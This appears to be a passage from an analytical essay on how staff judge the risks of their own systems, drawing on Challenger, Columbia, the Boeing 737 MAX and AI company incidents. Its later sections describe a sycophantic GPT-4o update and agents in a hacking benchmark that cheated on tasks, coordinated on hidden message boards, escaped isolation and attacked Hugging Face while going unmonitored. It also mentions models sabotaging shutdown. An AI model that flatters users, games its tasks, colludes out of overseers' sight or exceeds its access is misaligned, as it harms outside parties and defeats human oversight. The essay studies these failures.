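A researcher who gives a 5% chance of extinction from AI is judging the work of many companies over many years, while a release team has to judge one model that it built and may have to ship in three weeks. Someone can be pessimistic about AI in general and still be optimistic about the model their team is about to release.

In Ford and colleagues' survey, industry scientists and academics differed by 6 points on whether contaminants can affect wildlife behavior, but by 39 points on whether contaminants are doing so now. Grace and colleagues' question about extinction is also a general one about what AI could do in the future, so agreement on it doesn't mean that industry and academic researchers would interpret the same test log in the same way.

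Staff could agree with outsiders about the total risk from AI and still underrate their own part in it. Suppose that five companies build all the frontier models, and everyone inside and outside them puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. A survey of these estimates would find no affiliation bias. But suppose the staff of each company also think that their own models contribute 0.5 percentage points of this risk and the other four companies contribute 9.5. The five companies' estimates of their own contributions then add up to only 2.5 points, leaving 7.5 points that no company attributes to itself.

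Some companies may be more careful than others. But if everyone accepts the total of 10%, the five companies' contributions must add up to it, however unevenly the risk is spread. Researchers could therefore detect this kind of overplacement without knowing the true risk, by asking staff at every company to estimate both the total and their own company's contribution. This would help test reports that staff at rival companies each consider their own employer the responsible one.

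The claim that developers underrate risk is therefore too simple. The surveys give no good evidence that AI researchers in industry see less danger in AI overall than academics do. They don't show whether staff underrate the danger of the particular models they build. They also compare groups with one another, not with the actual risk, so industry and academic researchers could agree on a 5% risk and both be badly wrong.

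### If employees doubted their own company's models

Staff may also voice their doubts outside surveys. For example, many employees at an AI company might tell a reporter that they no longer believe its strongest internal model is safe to sell.

Employees usually have reasons to want a model released, such as their shares, their bonuses and the months they have spent working on it. Wishful thinking is therefore unlikely to explain why they say it is too dangerous. A company can benefit when people think its technology is frighteningly powerful, but that is a better reason to discount a chief executive's warning than an employee's private doubts.

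It would be much harder to say how common the doubts were. "Many" could mean 100 people in a company of several thousand, and alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who think everything is going well. The worried employees may also have little say over releases. If the 100 most worried people work on safety and the five who approve releases are all confident, readers would learn little about the judgment behind the next release from an accurate report on the staff's fears.

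Such doubts would fit Kunda's account of motivated reasoning if the model had repeatedly proved hard to contain, because repeated failures to contain it are harder to explain away than one ambiguous shutdown test. The same staff might still worry too little about models with less alarming results.

The words "no longer" imply that these employees changed their minds, and they would have done so while working for the company, so selection alone couldn't explain the change. They would also have become more alarmed, the opposite of what one would expect if working at an AI company steadily made people complacent.

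But they might have updated later than they should have. Both readers of the shutdown test started at 10%. The one who gives each independent warning its full weight would think the dangerous tendency more likely than not after two warnings, while the one who discounts the warnings would need six. A survey taken after the sixth warning would find both readers worried, so telling them apart would require an estimate from each after the second.

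## Accident inquiries in spaceflight and aviation

Surveys record what experts are willing to tell a researcher, but after a fatal accident, investigators can take testimony and read the memos and test reports that staff wrote before anyone knew the outcome. One of the fullest such records concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

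### Damage that became acceptable

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch these rings. The second ring was a backup, but a 1977 test showed that pressure bent the joint open instead of closed, which could leave the backup useless. A NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers didn't think the test proved there was a serious problem, and the design stayed the same.

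On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. After more damage in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held its pressure. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% as a reason to keep flying. In April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. That ring never sealed, and only the backup ring stopped the gas.

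Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", a formal flag on an unresolved problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, then waived it for six flights in a row. He explained the damage by saying that an air test before launch had been too weak to reveal a faulty ring, and that a stronger test would catch the next one. But both NASA and Thiokol knew that the stronger test could also blow holes in the putty that protected the rings.

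Some officials were reassured that gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it hasn't collapsed, because the beam shouldn't have cracked.

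### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and jet-black soot had blown past them. Cold stiffens rubber, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a bench test at 100°F, a seal stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

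The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the telephone conference that followed. Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by this advice but wouldn't launch against it. Mulloy asked whether NASA would have to wait until April. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed the seals on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that there had been much more soot on the cold flight, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't.

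Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and stopped when he realized he wasn't getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended the launch.

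Lund later testified that Thiokol usually had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready to fly. That night, he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Statisticians who later analyzed the earlier flights estimated that a launch at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's seals, carried at least a 13% risk of a catastrophic joint failure. A 13% risk is much too high to call a launch safe but much too low to prove that it will end in disaster, so it mattered a great deal which of the two Thiokol had to show.

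The managers had also looked only at flights with seal damage, which had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be less than 1 in 250. A University of Waterloo teaching sheet uses the case to show students the risk of judging a trend from incomplete data.

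Even in the complete data, the stronger air test could explain the damage instead of the cold, because all four cold flights came after NASA introduced that test. The commission's flight-by-flight table allows a comparison of only the 15 flights after the change. The joints between booster segments had damage on all four of the cold flights and on two of the 11 warmer ones. Chance would produce that result about once in 90 times. Cold still looks like the better explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the commission's comparison suggests.

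### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

Feynman found that people at NASA disagreed enormously about the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail:

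| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers at Rocketdyne thought their own engines were over 30 times safer than the engineers at Marshall did. This resembles the affiliation bias in toxicology, although Rocketdyne's engineers may also have understood the engines better because they built them. Feynman relied partly on informal interviews rather than a random sample, and he gathered his evidence after the accident, when engineers had a new reason to think the risk was high.

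The shuttle's flight record supports the engineers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in every 68. The probability of two or more losses in that many flights would be about 39% if the true risk were 1 in 100 per flight, but only about one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000.

The managers may not have believed their own figure, so it doesn't establish that they were biased. Feynman thought they might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure government funding. Alternatively, they might have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their engineers.

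### Pressure or gradual acceptance

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". On this reading, the managers wanted to say yes, so they demanded far more proof of danger than they would have demanded of safety. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had affected him much. He may have been sincere, but people often fail to notice such influence, as Moore and colleagues' experiments with buyers' and sellers' agents showed.

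The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broken the rules to keep to the schedule. In her view, the idea of what was normal within NASA's culture had slowly changed. Each time the seals showed new damage, engineers and managers analyzed it, agreed on a reason why the risk was acceptable, and recorded their decision. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

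Much of the record fits Vaughan's account. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters about every known case of seal damage and recommended that flights continue. Even Boisjoly was willing to keep flying under normal conditions, because he expected the backup ring to still seal in the first fraction of a second after ignition. He had warned of a catastrophe in writing, but he didn't ask NASA to stop all flights. If managers had been the only ones who wanted to believe that the seals were safe, we would expect more engineers to have objected, and much earlier.

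Vaughan's account can also help explain the reversed burden of proof. Earlier reviews had accepted the seals, so an engineer who wanted to stop the launch was challenging a settled decision and had to bring new evidence. Mulloy similarly defended himself by telling the commission that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules.

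Both explanations may be right. Gradual acceptance better explains the years in which damage became routine, while pressure better explains why a recommendation changed within half an hour without any new tests. They are hard to separate because the wish to keep flying may have influenced what each review accepted. NASA mostly loosened the limits, and when it tightened them by imposing the launch constraint, Mulloy waived the constraint every time.

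The two explanations have different implications for research on bias. If pressure distorted the managers' judgment, someone without a stake in the launch should have judged the seals more accurately. But if the whole group had come to see seal damage as normal, an employee with no stake but years of experience on the project might have been just as wrong as the managers.

### Officials who never heard the objection

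Neither explanation applies to the officials with the final say, because they never learned of the engineers' objection. They included Jesse Moore, the head of spaceflight at NASA, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, and Gene Thomas, the launch director. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known. Late that evening, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. He later told the commission that his level of management had resolved the issue and that no launch rule required him to report it.

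Information had been lost on its way up the hierarchy before. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of seal damage listed low temperature as a factor. By the time it reached the top-level review, it had been cut to a single chart that didn't mention temperature.

Aldrich suspected that the people at Marshall hadn't passed on the concern because they didn't think it was serious enough. If so, senior officials were uninformed because people below them had misjudged the danger. But they would have been equally uninformed if managers had known the danger was serious and concealed it. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the commission's view that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That description covers both managers who withheld what they knew and managers who misjudged the risk.

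### Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX

Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in a similar way. A piece of insulating foam broke off during launch in January 2003 and damaged the left wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return, killing its crew of seven. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which photographs existed. NASA had first treated this as a violation of the design and later as a routine repair. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers turned them down. The board that investigated the accident noted that the engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe.

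The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within about four seconds. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Relying on one sensor seemed tolerable because the pilots were the backup, much as damage to the first O-ring had seemed tolerable because there was a second, but nobody had shown that either backup would work when needed.

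Boeing's assumption was consistent with guidance from its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so its engineers may have made it in good faith. But a House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this test. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

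The first aircraft to crash had the same fault on a flight the day before. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit on that flight, and the crew switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down and landed safely. The plane then went back into service with a different crew and no third pilot.

### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and ratings after a failure differed significantly from both. The manager's ratings had benefited from luck, and NASA experience evidently didn't prevent this.

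In a second set of studies, participants made their own decisions about a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could fail. They all saw data on failures, but some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those participants chose a riskier option more often because the situation felt safer to them, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Asking people for probabilities may therefore miss this bias, since two managers might both put a risk at 1 in 100 while only one of them acts on it.

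Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more precautions after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened, and fewer if they noticed only that no harm had resulted. Airlines seem to behave similarly. According to Georgetown University, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved their safety after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after less dramatic near misses.

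A short calculation shows how much a harmless near miss can matter. Suppose that engineers see a 10% chance that a new seal has a flawed design. A sound seal would suffer harmless damage on 2% of flights and cause a disaster on 0.1%. A flawed one would suffer harmless damage on 40% of flights and cause a disaster on 10%. The risk on the first flight is therefore

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

By Bayes' rule, the first flight should change the engineers' estimates as follows:

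| What the engineers learn | Chance that the design is flawed | Risk on the next flight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 1.1% |
| The shuttle returned with an undamaged seal | 5% | 0.6% |
| The shuttle returned with a damaged seal | 69% | 6.9% |
| The shuttle returned, but nobody inspected the seal | 9% | 1.0% |

The near miss should make the engineers about six times as worried as before the flight. A manager who records it only as a safe return ignores the seal inspection and will become slightly less worried.

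Later flights that survive seal damage can be reassuring. Suppose the engineers now accept that the seals will often be damaged, and think the chance of such damage destroying the shuttle is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, an average of 11%. After ten flights with damaged seals and no disaster, their estimate should fall to about 4%. NASA's managers therefore had some reason to take comfort from past flights. But a 4% risk is still high, and the estimate applies only if the next flight is like the previous ten, whereas Challenger's seals were 22 degrees colder than any that had flown before.

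### Studying only the disasters

Investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the warnings that came true. But there were other warnings before Challenger's launch. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* (1988) describes a fear that the main engines would suck in ice during liftoff, which they didn't. If ice had destroyed the shuttle, the inquiry might have treated the debate about the seals as a distraction.

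Inquiries also rarely show how often similar warnings come before a safe flight. Suppose that 1 launch in 100 ends in disaster, and that engineers object before 90% of the disasters and 20% of the safe launches. An investigator who studied only disasters would find that managers had ignored a warning in 90% of cases, and might conclude that they were reckless. Yet about 96% of objections would come before a safe launch. Objections would still be useful, since the risk of disaster would be about 4.3% after an objection and 0.13% without one. But managers who always heeded them would delay about 21 launches in 100.

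The outcome also affects which decisions investigators examine at all. If the risk to Challenger was 13%, most launches approved in the same way would have succeeded. After a successful launch, the same conference, with the same arguments and change of mind, would have left little record beyond a few faxes. NASA might even have cited the flight as evidence that the seals worked in the cold.

Feynman partly addressed this problem by examining parts of the shuttle that hadn't failed. Challenger's main engines had worked perfectly, but he found that NASA's standards for them had slipped in much the same way as those for the boosters. NASA had at first certified parts for half the time that two test samples had run without failing. After cracks appeared in some turbine blades, it allowed blades to run for as long as the earliest cracked ones had, and then stopped counting a crack as a failure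 unless the blade broke. But a separate group tested the flight software as a skeptical customer would, and Feynman saw no sign that standards had slipped there. So standards can slip without causing an accident, and they don't slip everywhere, even within one agency.

A fair comparison would start with all launches, or a random sample of them, and collect the same kinds of documents for each. Readers who didn't know the outcomes would then rate how strong the warnings were and record who objected and whether managers had relaxed a limit. They would need the original documents, because testimony given after an accident reflects what the witnesses know about it. To test for motivated reasoning, researchers would also need to check whether managers had scrutinized reassuring results as closely as alarming ones.

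Two lost shuttles are too few for such a study. If engineers objected before 20% of launches regardless of the danger, there would still be a 4% chance that objections preceded both losses. Researchers would do better to count lesser problems, such as damaged seals or cracked blades, which happen often enough to compare. They could then see whether launches that went ahead over an objection had more of these problems than other launches under similar conditions.

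## Incidents at AI companies

Outsiders know much less about AI companies' decisions than the Challenger commission learned about NASA's, because the companies write most of the accounts and choose what goes into them. But some of these accounts describe how staff interpreted troubling model behavior.

### An update that felt slightly off

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday.

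According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most of the evidence before the launch was favorable. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

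Experienced staff at OpenAI chat with each new model before launch to get a feel for it. Some of them said the updated model's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because users had liked the model, and a week later called that "the wrong call". It did not name the people who made the decision.

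The user trial was poor evidence on this question. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had also added to the model's training signals. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trial.

Suppose the staff thought there was a 10% chance that the update had a serious fault, and that testers would be three times as likely to feel uneasy if it did. The testers' unease should raise the estimate to 25%. Someone who thinks users would be one-fifth as likely to enjoy a faulty model will then lower it to about 6% after users enjoy the model in a trial. But if the fault is sycophancy, users are at least as likely to enjoy the faulty model as a sound one, so the estimate should stay at 25% or rise.

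People can make this mistake without any wish to launch. OpenAI also had little reason to expect trouble, since it thought the update was subtle and didn't plan to announce it. Motivated reasoning is possible too, because the deciders trusted the evidence that favored a launch over the evidence that didn't. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know what OpenAI did when testers liked a model and users disliked it. If it trusted the users then too, it was putting too much faith in user trials.

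The testers' unease reached the people at OpenAI who decided on the launch, so a failure to pass on information explains little of what happened. But the unease reached them as a vague impression, and such impressions carried little weight in the launch process. OpenAI used its tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress, and the results seldom stopped a launch. As at Thiokol, people who had doubts about a launch had to prove them justified.

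OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or rival, so it doesn't support the idea that the company deliberately traded safety for speed. This omission is only weak evidence against that idea, because a company would probably rather admit to misreading its data than to rushing. An honest error, made easier by the launch rules, fits the published facts best. But much depends on the testers' record. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and if testers had also felt uneasy about most of the good ones, ignoring them this time was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

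### From late May to July 21

The second case did more harm to outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

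Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They set up an unauthorized message board where they shared discoveries, and some gained access to the internet. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August, together with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives the following sequence:

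| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
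| July 7 | The repairs seemed to have worked | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | A new alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Investigated, and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Stolen credentials linked the agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face and started containing the agents |

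The agents had set up a new message board by July 8, and they attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI recognized its part in the attack a week after it ended and almost eight weeks after the team first saw the forbidden activity. It told the public on July 21.

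The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters timeline in which Hugging Face had already called in the FBI by then and the two companies didn't communicate until around July 20. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of July 17, unless the earlier contact was a routine customer inquiry that Reuters didn't count.

The inquiry of July 17 is the clearest sign of sincere ignorance in the record. People who suspected that their own agents had broken into a company would be unlikely to begin by asking whether their data was safe there. But the inquiry only indicates what the people who asked believed, and others at OpenAI had seen the agents reach the internet in May.

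### How staff read the warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized OpenAI's report by saying that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's staff seem both to have overlooked signs and to have failed to act on signs they noticed.

The on-call staff on June 27 had an obvious innocent explanation for the security alarm. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an ordinary run could easily set it off. Suppose agents break out of their limits in 2% of runs, and the alarm sounds in 90% of those runs and 30% of ordinary ones. The chance of a breakout after an alarm is then only about 6%, and letting the run continue might be sensible.

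But the responders had more evidence than the alarm. OpenAI reports that they traced the activity to agents using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. If responders would find this in half of all breakouts and 1% of ordinary runs, the chance of a breakout rises from 6% to about 75%. These numbers are invented, but agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate should seldom exchange messages in ordinary runs. The advice to continue is therefore much harder to defend than it would have been if the responders had known only about the alarm.

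OpenAI gave no reason for the advice, which is consistent with several explanations. The on-call staff may have thought the agents were doing what the test required, or may not have known that the agents were supposed to work separately. They may have been reluctant to interrupt colleagues' work, which would have given them a motive to believe the innocent explanation. They may also have been unsure of their authority, as OpenAI later wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run.

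A failure to pass information to the people who needed it clearly played a part on July 5. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. But responders had identified one eight days earlier, and a team had seen an agent using one in late May.

These leaders also handled the event mainly as a security problem. The security team closed the route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which accidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI later wrote that people had not yet understood the wider implications for alignment, meaning whether the model was pursuing the goals its developers intended. If the problem was a hole in the software, closing it was enough and the tests could restart. But a model that looked for a way around every obstacle would look for another hole, and the model found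 one within about a day of the restart.

Staff face much the same choice when a model sabotages its own shutdown. They can attribute the behavior to a flaw in the setup or to a tendency in the model. Attributing it to the setup was again more convenient, because it allowed testing to resume in two days. But security engineers spend their careers finding and closing holes, so habit would lead them to that explanation even if they had no interest in the schedule. The setup did have a hole, so they were partly right.

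Missing information only partly excuses the decision. The responders didn't know about the message board, but they had found a hidden account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. They also revoked the agents' credentials, so they presumably knew that agents were involved. That alone was a reason to ask what the model would do next.

### Trust in the test environment

OpenAI already had a system that reads models' written reasoning and flags signs of misbehavior. It ran on many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The version that existed in early July might have missed more, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to make the system better at catching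 this kind of behavior.

OpenAI removed the safeguards that block dangerous requests because it needed to measure the models' full ability. That need doesn't obviously explain the lack of monitoring, since staff can read a model's reasoning without hindering the model. Perhaps monitoring every test cost too much. Or perhaps staff thought that a sealed environment didn't need watching, which would be an illusion of control in the wider sense. They had tested the environment and it did restrict the agents, so their mistake would be expecting too much protection from it.

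It may also have been a mistake most careful people would have made. One of the outside investigators, a specialist in such risks, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning. If a specialist didn't foresee the attack, it's unfair to blame a security engineer at OpenAI for not predicting it in spring. By July, however, OpenAI's staff had seen things the investigator had not.

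OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day, with different emphases. In the technical report, it called the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of circumstances, including impossible tasks and very persistent models. In the shorter account, it called the incident a "warning shot" and reported that complex cheating and unauthorized messages had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. A similar incident is unlikely if the cause was a rare combination of circumstances, but probable if it was a growing tendency. The earlier episodes in May and June support the second description, although none led to an attack on the same scale.

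Fortune (2026) describes another episode, in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to communicate. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. Outside researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. If they are right, some people at OpenAI recognized this kind of behavior as a problem and acted on it. That would make it harder to attribute the response to Hugging Face to a company-wide belief that such behavior was harmless. But the researchers were guessing at the staff's reasons from a pattern of web visits.

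### The limits of the outside inquiry

The outside inquiry was unusually open for the industry. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, work at its offices for a total of six days. The researchers received more than a thousand complete records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

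The outside investigators learned much about the agents but almost nothing about the staff, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. Most of the records they read came from July 7 to July 13, so they couldn't examine why a team's observation in May had led to nothing. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

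Wijk and colleagues also disclosed a pressure on their own judgment. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they said this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Outside evaluators who need a company's cooperation also have a stake in what they report, so they are only partly independent.

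The agents' reasoning is far better documented than that of the people who supervised them. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered its goal. Another refused to join because it judged the attack clearly unethical. No comparable record exists for the person who advised on June 27 that the run could continue. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, criticized OpenAI's report for containing essentially no employee reasoning.

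The on-call staff's notes might settle part of the question. If the staff considered whether the agents had escaped control and rejected the idea for weak reasons, motivated reasoning would be a more likely explanation. If the idea never came up, they may have lacked the information or experience to think of it. If they thought it likely and let the run continue anyway, they made a deliberate trade-off. A chronology of alerts and actions alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

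### Two employees and a schedule

In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* reported that, months before the attack, two employees had emailed executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

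OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has channels for reporting them, and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers find. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, states that Pusateri also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and said that it had slowed some of its research. In these remarks, he did not dispute the exchange of emails.

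The warning was general, but it identified a weakness that mattered in July, when no system was monitoring the agents' reasoning. The executives had heard the concern, so missing information doesn't explain their decision, at least about the monitoring gap. The reason they gave in response had nothing to do with whether the concern was correct.

This is the best evidence in these cases for a deliberate trade-off. Even so, it leaves open how dangerous the executives thought the gap was. Suppose that proper monitoring would have cost $50 million in delays and halved the probability, p, of an incident that would do $1 billion of damage. Monitoring is then worth its cost if

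0.5 × p × $1 billion > $50 million

which is true whenever p is above 10%. An executive who put the risk at 3% would refuse the request and cite the schedule. So would an executive who put it at 40% but counted only the $200 million of damage that would fall on OpenAI, because for that person the risk would have to exceed 50% before monitoring paid off. The first executive might have a biased belief or might just be wrong. The second sees the danger clearly and leaves other people to bear most of it. Both could have sent the same email.

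The report also doesn't establish who sent the reply, though employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, isn't closely involved. The two employees are anonymous, and the Times published its account after the attack had made their warning look prescient. Executives at a large company may receive many such emails, and nobody has reported how many of the others were mistaken.

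David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned from the company in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

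If that is right, OpenAI can release a flawed model without anyone having underestimated the risk, because its method accepts some failures in order to learn from them. The method worked tolerably well for the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI replaced within days. It works much less well for the Hugging Face attack, because a company can't reverse a break-in the way it can reverse a bad update.

Warnings also depend on whether staff feel safe giving them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of those two, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the outside inquiry and said OpenAI gave communication with METR as the reason. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said all three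 had broken rules on sensitive information more than once.

The public record doesn't show who is right. But the three also said their dismissal had frightened former colleagues, and that could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for it. Staff who fear for their jobs will write fewer emails like the two the Times saw. Executives would then receive fewer warnings and could sincerely conclude that there was less to worry about.

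### When companies held back

Other decisions went against the companies' commercial interest. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, an outside research group, later confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear.

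If staff always leaned towards judging models safe, Anthropic would have found reasons to doubt its hacking tests, but it didn't. It may even have been slightly more alarmed than the evidence warranted. The restriction also temporarily cost it money by delaying most of the potential sales by about two months. In June it publicly launched a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

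A dangerous ability is easier for a developer to accept than a dangerous tendency. A model either breaks into a system or fails to, which leaves less room for interpretation than the question of why it did something. Concluding that a model is too powerful to sell is also partly flattering, because building such a model is an impressive achievement. A team could therefore judge its model's abilities soberly and still be too quick to excuse the model's behavior. Caution about releasing a model also doesn't prevent incidents during tests. Anthropic, like Google and Meta, has disclosed that its AI systems left a test environment and attacked outside systems without the company's knowledge.

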